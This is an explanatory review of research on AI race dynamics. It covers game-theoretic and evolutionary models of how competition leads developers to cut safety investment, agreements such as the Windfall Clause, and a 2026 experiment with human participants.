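# Early Analyses of AI Race Dynamics and Cooperation on Safety, and the Commitments They Led To

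## Why competition might make AI developers cut safety

AI race dynamics are the effects of competition on how quickly and how carefully companies and states build artificial intelligence. A developer, meaning a company or laboratory that builds advanced AI systems, can put its time, money and computing power into making a system more capable or into making it safe and secure. If rivals are close behind, it may decide to put less into safety than it would without competition. Between 2013 and 2022, a fairly small group of researchers, some of them employed by a developer, tried to work out when this would happen and how competing developers might prevent it. Developers later included the same reasoning in their published safety policies.

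For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score. The panel estimated a 16.6% chance that they would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026, but Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic, one of the six, has a 2026 policy in which some commitments depend on what its competitors do.

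### What safety costs, and what being first is worth

Safety investment is the time, money and computing power that a developer spends on making a system safe and secure instead of building it faster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists collecting and curating data, testing, research into social effects, and sometimes new technical work to establish that the system is reliable. Developers may also have to hold back a release or drop a project. They can lose performance, as when a manufacturer caps the speed of a self-driving car, or revenue, as when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

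The trade-off is clearest in computing power. In Gan's model, a developer divides its chips among serving customers (a share *i*), research into more capable systems (*x*) and safety research (*s*), so that *i* + *x* + *s* = 1. His baseline sets *x* at 0.50 and *s* at 0.05, which leaves 0.45 for customers. These figures are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements of any company, but whatever the numbers, if *s* rises, *i* or *x* has to fall. Safety work may still speed up development a little. Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety speeds it up less than the same money spent elsewhere.

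Losing time hurts a developer only if a competitor can take advantage of the delay. Economists say a company has a first-mover advantage when releasing a technology first gains it something that later entrants cannot easily take away. The company can patent its innovations or keep them secret, and continue selling the better product while customers get used to it and find it difficult to switch. It can also secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. The advantage is larger if latecomers catch up slowly, and it would be largest if progress came in sudden leaps, because the next best system might then be years behind.

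Coming second also has advantages, since a follower can free-ride on the leader's research, learn from the leader's customers and wait until regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite researchers who argue that these benefits often outweigh those of going first, but do not claim to know whether this is true of AI. Their paper examines the more pessimistic cases, in which the first-mover advantage is at least moderate. Most arguments about AI races depend on the same condition, because a developer has little reason to give up safety for speed if speed brings little benefit.

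Some of the harm from an unsafe system also falls on people who had no say in building or buying it. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders and so is not counted by whoever makes the decision. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside the vehicles. In AI, biased software for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to hurt the defendants than the authorities that buy it. A company will tend to spend too little on preventing harm that it does not pay for, even if it has no rivals.

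Competition adds another externality, this one among the developers themselves. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any one developer destroys the stakes of all of them. A developer that speeds up therefore keeps all of the private gain but bears only part of the added danger. With three equal developers, each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

### A game with two developers

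Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of choices for each, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each player.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each cooperate or defect. Askell and colleagues use "cooperate" to mean keeping safety investment at an acceptable level, and "defect" to mean letting it fall below that level. They stress that two developers can cooperate by holding to the same safety standard while still competing over research and customers. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters.

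| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, because defecting gets it to market before its slower rival. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and each gets 1 when it could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

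A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in the table, because a developer that switches to cooperating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either developer can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. In this game, developers will therefore break an unenforced promise to cooperate, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

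The prisoner's dilemma is the starkest form of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. An older definition, from the social theorist Jon Elster, required that each player do better by not cooperating whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues loosened this to require only that each player expect to do better by not cooperating, given what they think the others will do. Their definition therefore also covers the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice as long as the other player cooperates too.

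The table leaves out the public, which does not always benefit when companies solve their collective action problems. In a price war, every seller would like prices to stay high, but each undercuts the rest and customers gain. Antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end such competition. Companies that pollute face the same kind of problem, but their failure to solve it harms the public. Askell and colleagues put competition over safety in the same category as pollution, provided that it leaves AI systems less safe than both society and the developers themselves would want.

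### How small cuts add up

Real developers repeatedly adjust their level of safety and watch their rivals do the same, rather than choosing once between two levels. In a race to the bottom, each developer lowers its safety investment because its rivals have done so or because it expects them to.

Suppose two developers, A and B, are level and each plans six months of testing. A cuts its testing to five months and moves a month ahead. B, now expecting to come second, cuts to four. They continue until neither can gain from another cut. By then they may well be level again, with one month of testing each, and both are about to release systems more dangerous than the ones they had planned.

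*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, described cuts to safety as a ratchet that continues until the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, which may be very dangerous. Askell and colleagues thought the cuts could continue until winning brought the winner almost no benefit. A developer might even release a system it considered worse than no system if it thought a rival's victory would be worse. The process can begin before anyone has cut safety, because a developer that merely suspects its rival of planning to test less has a reason to test less itself.

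### Races with and without a finish line

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race ends when one team builds the first powerful AI. Many early writers assumed a finish line like this because they thought progress might be sudden enough for the winner to leave everyone else behind. Askell and colleagues considered that case speculative. They pointed to the possibility of a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and no particular invention ends the contest.

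A perpetual race still rewards speed, but the pressure to cut safety is strongest when the competitors are close together. A leader far in front has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Economists who study such races have found that they tend to end in a monopoly for the leader. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster, and perpetual racing continues if that risk is low but is ruled out if it is high.

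Cooperation is also more likely if the race has no finish line. Developers that expect to compete again next year can respond to a broken promise in the next round, and customers and regulators have time to react. A race with a finish line is closer to the single round in the table. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress could have much the same effect, even without a sudden leap, because regulation and liability would be too slow to keep up.

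The subject here is competition between companies, but people also use "AI race" for the rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in that rivalry: a state could be overtaken, it could set off a war, or humanity could lose control of the technology. Companies compete mostly for customers, money and staff, and governments can impose the same safety rule on all of them. States have no such authority above them, so Rendall and colleagues expect a race to the bottom between states to be harder to control. The rivalry between states affects competition between companies mainly when a government declines to regulate its own developers for fear of losing ground abroad. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump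 administration, use this argument.

### Who was writing, 2013 to 2022

The literature starts with *Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page technical report issued in October 2013 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Two quite different lines of work appeared in July 2019. One was the paper from OpenAI's policy researchers, which has no formal model and draws on the law and economics of product safety.

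The other came from evolutionary game theorists, who model a population in which successful strategies spread, rather than a player who calculates the best move. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the competitors into safe ones, which spend resources on safety and advance at speed 1, and unsafe ones, which do not, and which advance at some speed greater than 1 but run a risk of disaster. The paper gives the lack of sufficient data on such a race as its reason for using a model. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues then examined how rewards and punishments would change the result.

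*Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If hostility is high and the gap is small, the lagging state is willing to cut corners on safety, and in that case catching up lowers the shared risk.

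### Race talk as a cause of racing

One of the earliest warnings in this literature was about describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at the University of Cambridge, distinguished the risks of this narrative from the risks of an actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

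The payoffs above suggest how talk could do this. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference, because defecting is the better choice whatever a developer believes about its rival. But suppose a developer at first values defecting against a cooperative rival at 2 instead of 4, so that cooperating, at 3, is better. If enough people tell the developer that the winner will take everything, it may come to value defecting at 4. It is then in a prisoner's dilemma, although nothing about the technology has changed. Talk can also change what a developer expects, by persuading it that its rival has already defected.

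Han and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that believing in a race may make people feel they must cut corners to win, whether or not the race is real. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a loop in which governments invest in AI for fear of missing out, and their investment reinforces the narrative that caused the fear.

It is hard to say how strong the effect of the rhetoric is, because it is difficult to separate from the effect of the competition it describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves thought that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and China's announcement of its ambitions. A government's actions may also not match the rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues observe that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced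 chips for China, which is odd for a government that believes it is in a race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent judgement that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they fear that China may yet feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

Askell and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own analysis of companies. They did not believe that profit was developers' only motive, but they assumed it was in order to analyse something close to a worst case. They asked readers to remember that this was a simplification, because treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

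## The 2013 model "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong and colleagues derived their ratchet from a game simple enough to solve by hand, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its skill and resources. Capabilities are drawn independently at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 that chooses safety 0.2 and scores 0.4.

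The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds first. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. "Racing to the Precipice" leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

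The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a little safety, but if μ is 10, giving up safety rarely makes up for a lack of capability. The examples below use μ = 1 unless otherwise noted.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. "Racing to the Precipice" finds the Nash equilibrium in three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

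### When nobody knows any capability

Teams that know nothing about their capabilities have no reason to choose differently, so suppose that all of them choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing to a rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the cut brings an expected gain of ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

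*s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1.

With two teams and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk is 0. With five teams and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.2 and the risk is 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the case in which a team does not know its own capability was close to the real situation, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

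### When each team knows only its own

A team can now choose its safety level based on its capability, *x*. More capable teams still get higher scores, so a team wins if all its rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Cutting safety by ε lets it overtake rivals with capabilities up to *x* + ε/(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Because more capable teams give up part of their advantage for safety, scores are closer together than capabilities, and a small cut overtakes more rivals than it would if safety were constant.

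Setting the gain from a cut equal to its cost, as before, and cancelling the terms they share leaves *e*(*n* − 1)*s*/(1 − *s*′) = *x*. The solution is a straight line:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1.

With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. In general, the winner's average capability is *n*μ/(*n* + 1). As long as μ is no greater than *en* − *e* + 1, the risk is therefore

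1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

The numerator is *n* times μ. In plain-text copies of the report, the *n* can look like an exponent. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, the formula gives 1 − 2/4.5, or about 0.56. For larger values of μ, some teams are capable enough to choose complete safety, and the risk becomes (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ].

### When everyone's capability is public

Only the top two teams matter in this case. Call the leader's margin in capability Δ and suppose that the leader has chosen safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which would give the runner-up a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *es* is no greater than Δ. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake:

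*s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

The leader always wins this race, and the danger comes from the safety it gives up to protect its lead. If *e* = 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 can choose complete safety. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the top two teams are tied, disaster is certain.

This leaves both teams worse off. With a margin of 0.1 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the runner-up's is 0.1. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the runner-up would get 0.5. But the runner-up could then cut its safety to just under 0.9, win, and get almost 0.9. The leader knows this, so it cannot rely on an agreement that nobody enforces.

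The average margin is μ/(*n* + 1). With two teams and *e* = 1, the winner's average safety is therefore 1/3, so the risk is 2/3, the same as with private information. At *e* = 0.5, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead in a quarter of races and takes no risk in those, and the risk over all races is about 0.42. The general formula for the risk is 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ is below *e*. If μ is larger, the formula has an additional term, + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ], because safety cannot go above 1.

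The risk of disaster at μ = 1 is as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that ignorance was the safest case. They called this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from people learning something true. In the model, private information can never make the race safer than ignorance. The most capable team possible, with *x* = μ, chooses a safety level of μ/(*en* − *e* + 1), and weaker teams choose less. Because *e* is at most 1, even the most capable team's level is never more than μ/(*en*), the level every team chooses in ignorance.

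The pressure to cut safety starts with the weakest teams. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities must allow for a 1/*n* chance of winning, and so of suffering from its own carelessness. A team that knows it is weak will almost certainly lose, so it risks almost nothing by cutting safety. When it does, the team just above it has to cut safety too to stay ahead, and the pressure passes up to the strongest team.

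Whether it is better for teams to know about each other as well as themselves depends on enmity and on μ. With public information, lower enmity reduces the lead a team needs before it will choose complete safety, and the risk falls to 0 as *e* approaches 0. With private information, the leader still faces pressure from less capable teams. For two teams at μ = 1, the risk falls only to 1/3, however small the enmity becomes. This is why public information is safer than private information at *e* = 0.5.

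Private information is safer when capability matters a great deal. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1% if capabilities are private and 10% if they are public. Under private information only weak teams take risks, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. Under public information the winner takes risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability, however capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that private information is safer than public at maximal enmity, but their formulas give the same risk for both until μ exceeds 1.

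In the table, information raises the risk from 0 to about a half for two moderately hostile teams. It hardly changes the risk for five very hostile teams, which would take most of the risk anyway.

A commenter in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the report, objected to the claim about a team's knowledge of its own progress. Safety spending may change greatly over time, and a laboratory's leaders might raise it sharply once they believed their work was becoming dangerous. In the model, a team that learns its capability learns only how likely it is to win. If it also learned how close it was to a disaster, the same knowledge could make it more careful.

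### More teams usually make things worse

Adding a team raises the risk both when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when all capabilities are public, except where teams choose complete safety anyway. When capabilities are unknown, an extra team lowers everyone's chance of winning. Each team then has less reason to worry about the danger of its own system, but cutting safety still improves its chances by as much as before. When capabilities are public, an extra team narrows the leader's average margin, from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five.

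With private information, adding teams has two opposing effects on risk. Each team takes more risk at any given capability, but the top team is likely to be more capable, and capable teams are careful. The second effect outweighs the first only at high μ. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from about 10% to 22%.

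Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most useful step. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and would require making sure that the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities. A company that enters the race for the sake of safety also adds a team, so in most versions of the model it would do more good than harm only if it lowered enmity or made the winner more careful in some other way.

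### If safety costs less, or nothing

The model assumes that safety always slows a team down at the same rate. If safety slowed teams half as much, a team's score would be *c* − *s*/2, and the game would be identical to the original with μ doubled. For two teams with *e* = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 1/2 to 0 with no information, from 2/3 to 1/3 with private information, and from 2/3 to 0.42 with public information. Private information is therefore safer than public information at μ = 2, though the two are equally risky at μ = 1, and having no information is safest in both cases.

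Making safety easier to achieve may help less than this suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a form of risk compensation in which making the riskiest technologies safer encourages rivals who had been avoiding them to use them. This can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

If safety had no downside, or made a system better, every team would choose *s* = 1 and there would be no race to the bottom. Another commenter in *ai arms race* thought this was partly true of AI, because a developer that lets useless or malicious programs flourish inside its system will not have an effective product. Developers therefore have a reason to fix failures that make the product less effective. This incentive doesn't cover dangers that stay hidden until after the race, so the model's conclusions still apply to them.

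### If luck matters, or losing is not so bad

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on *m*, the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 6, a state that leads by 0.2 in score has about a 77% chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the game becomes the one from 2013.

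Luck generally makes the race safer, since a state has less reason to cut corners if doing so improves its chances only a little. The race is still at least as safe when states know nothing as when each knows only its own capability. But public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, it is more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. With public information, some states learn that they are too far behind to bother racing, while others learn that they are close enough to gamble. The first effect is stronger in less decisive races.

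"Racing to the Precipice" illustrates both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly revealed a small Soviet lead, and the United States sped up its satellite programme to catch up. Each example was chosen to fit one combination of gap and information, so the two illustrate the mechanism more than they test it.

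Losing may also be less bad than the report's starkest examples assume. *ai arms race* says that companies want the best AI at every stage because intermediate systems are valuable. A team that earns money along the way loses less when a rival finishes first, which the model can represent with a lower *e*. A lower *e* either reduces the risk or leaves it at 0 in all three information cases. But if the fastest team also wins the intermediate prizes, there will be pressure to cut back on safety at every stage.

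### If the losers can also cause a disaster

In the model, only the winner's level of safety affects the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defended this in a footnote, arguing that a team whose carelessness causes a disaster first has in effect built the first AI and so has won. This argument works if there is only one dangerous moment, but if several teams test or use dangerous systems along the way, a loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster.

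Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them, so the risk rises in all three information cases. In the two-team example with *e* = 1, μ = 1 and no information, an equal split halves the safety each team chooses, from 0.5 to 0.25, and raises the risk of disaster from 0.5 to 0.75. The original assumption therefore makes the race look safer than it does when the loser's safety also counts.

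Gan's 2026 model allows a catastrophe to start at any laboratory, and he also finds that more competitors increase the danger. If each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. *To regulate or not*, by contrast, assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, which loses its gains, so it leaves out the shared harm central to the 2013 model.

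### If the teams can make agreements

The teams in the model choose without talking to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams with better relations might agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium, but did not model how. Talking alone would not be enough, because the runner-up would still be tempted to cut safety to 0.9.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a binding agreement to the model. Each team promises to give a share of its profits to good causes if it wins, and the promise takes effect only once every team has signed. This makes winning less valuable relative to losing, which affects the teams' choices in the same way as lower enmity. Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 pledge half the prize and value the donations as highly as profits they keep. Their effective enmity is then 0.5, and with public information the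 risk falls from 0.67 to 0.42. If they value the donations only 60% as highly as profits they keep, effective enmity falls only to 0.625 and the risk to 0.49.

In this version, a dangerous race makes an agreement more attractive because the teams have more to gain from safety. Bova and colleagues also found that teams would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning who was ahead. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company that won the race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

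Some agreements might need no enforcement. *The IAEA Solution*, on technology races between states, describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is within certain sizes. The leader's margin therefore matters here too, because it affects whether rivals can reach an agreement.

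### If the race has more than one round

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to its rivals. This assumption matters most for the result about information. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the 2013 model leaves out observing rivals and coordinating over time. In their model, two companies develop a technology until each decides to stop permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither develops the technology beyond a definite point. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep racing until a disaster occurs.

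Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model in which companies can pause and restart. They note that AI companies' deployed systems are public while their internal ones are often private. The longer a company can hide its internal progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a safe pace.

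These findings are compatible with the 2013 result because they concern a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues asked what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice. In the 2026 models, companies learn what their rivals are doing while they can still react, so one company's restraint can depend on another's. Publishing capability test results could have both effects, by revealing a narrow lead and by showing that nobody has secretly sped up.

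A narrow lead is also less consistently dangerous in a race with several rounds. In the multi-round model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the risk between very hostile states falls when a capable laggard catches up with the leader, whereas in the 2013 model catching up makes disaster certain. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in either model.

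## Race models from 2019 to 2026 and an experiment with people

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once and nobody earns anything before the finish. *To regulate or not*, the evolutionary model from 2019, spreads the race over multiple rounds. In each round, two developers share a small benefit, *b*, from the products they already have. The first to complete *W* steps also wins a much larger prize, *B*. Playing SAFE costs a developer *c* and moves it one step per round, while playing UNSAFE is free and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *p* of losing everything it has gained. If it plays UNSAFE half the time, the risk is half as large.

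The main examples have a population of 100 developers. Occasionally, one developer compares its results with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their rival's previous move.

### Two thresholds

Suppose the final prize is worth far more than all the benefits on the way to it. The values of *b* and *c* then hardly matter, and a developer's average payoff per round, in units of *B*/*W*, is as follows:

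| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

Two safe developers tie and split the prize. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes the whole prize unless a disaster occurs. The factor *s* appears because an unsafe developer finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and so earns the prize at a faster rate.

Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

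*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safety spreads is another matter. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a developer meets each kind of rival equally often, so its success depends on the sum of its row. Safety does better if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Above this value, the safe strategy is risk-dominant, meaning that a single safe newcomer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a single unsafe newcomer is to convert a safe one. Both results match the thresholds in *To regulate or not*.

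If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. At *p* = 0.6, two safe developers get 0.5 each, and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each. But when an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer gets 0.6 and the safe one gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe developers take over most of the population.

A developer that starts safe and then copies its rival does no better here than one that is always safe, because it falls behind in the first round, never catches up and loses the prize. The thresholds are therefore the same for both strategies.

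Even above 0.78, a developer gains nothing by becoming safe alone when its rival is unsafe, because it would lose the race. Both developers being unsafe is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, and the population leaves it only because developers sometimes try or copy a strategy by chance. A few companies that calculated their best moves could remain unsafe.

### When regulation helps

With *s* = 1.5, the model has three ranges of risk:

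| Risk of disaster, *p* | Better for developers | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows work that was worth the risk |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Makes developers better off |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Changes little |

A regulator therefore has to know roughly how dangerous corner-cutting is and how much time it saves. Regulation is useful over a wider range when there are more competitors, because a safe developer gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too, which becomes less likely as their number grows. Extending the calculation to five developers raises the upper threshold from 0.78 to about 0.94 and leaves the lower one at 0.33.

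The low-risk range depends on two generous assumptions: that finishing sooner is valuable in itself, and that only the developers' payoffs count. If developers cared only about the size of the prize, two unsafe developers would expect (1 − *p*)/2 each and two safe ones 1/2, so safety would be better for them at any level of risk. *To regulate or not* also considers disasters that hurt the other competitors, which doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, but it still leaves out the public. If people outside the race could be hurt too, there would be less truly harmless work for regulation to slow down.

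In a very long race the advice can be reversed, because the prize is too distant to matter and developers compete for each round's income. Suppose *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, and that customers discover unsafe work half the time and refuse to buy it. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. At *p* = 0.2, two unsafe ones would earn 1.2 each. But a developer facing an unsafe rival earns 1.8 instead of 1.2 by being safe, since it often gets the whole market. Being safe also earns slightly more against a safe rival. Both developers therefore choose safety and earn less than if both were unsafe, so the paper recommends less monitoring to encourage risk-taking. This too would be bad advice if a disaster did enough harm to other people.

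### If some developers have more rivals than others

In the 2019 model, any developer can compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks in which each competes only with its neighbours. Very little changes if everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on a grid. Unsafe behaviour becomes less common on networks with a few hubs, which are developers that compete with many others at once. The range in which regulation is useful also shrinks on these networks but does not disappear.

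This happens because a developer's success is its total payoff from all its races. Hubs can therefore earn much more than others, and their neighbours tend to copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals, most of the benefit disappeared.

They then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most connections. In a short race with intermediate risk, making the hubs safe led many others to become safe. In a long race, a single safe developer at the largest hub was enough to make the whole population safe in most runs, even if a little more risk-taking would have been beneficial. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies. But the simulations used populations of up to about a thousand developers, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Those companies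 also compete directly with one another, which is closer to the original model than to a network with hubs.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, 340 of whom finished, and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs.

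Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, knowing the rival's last move and both companies' positions. Safe moved the company one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each company earned 1 point if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each time a round finished. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points.

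A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race, but this did not harm anyone else. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not. The group with a maximum of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others.

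The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win. In a race of the expected nine rounds, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum is 90%.

The rival's previous move mattered more. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This kind of response could start a race to the bottom. However, it is a correlation, and Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. In the type of regression they had planned in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

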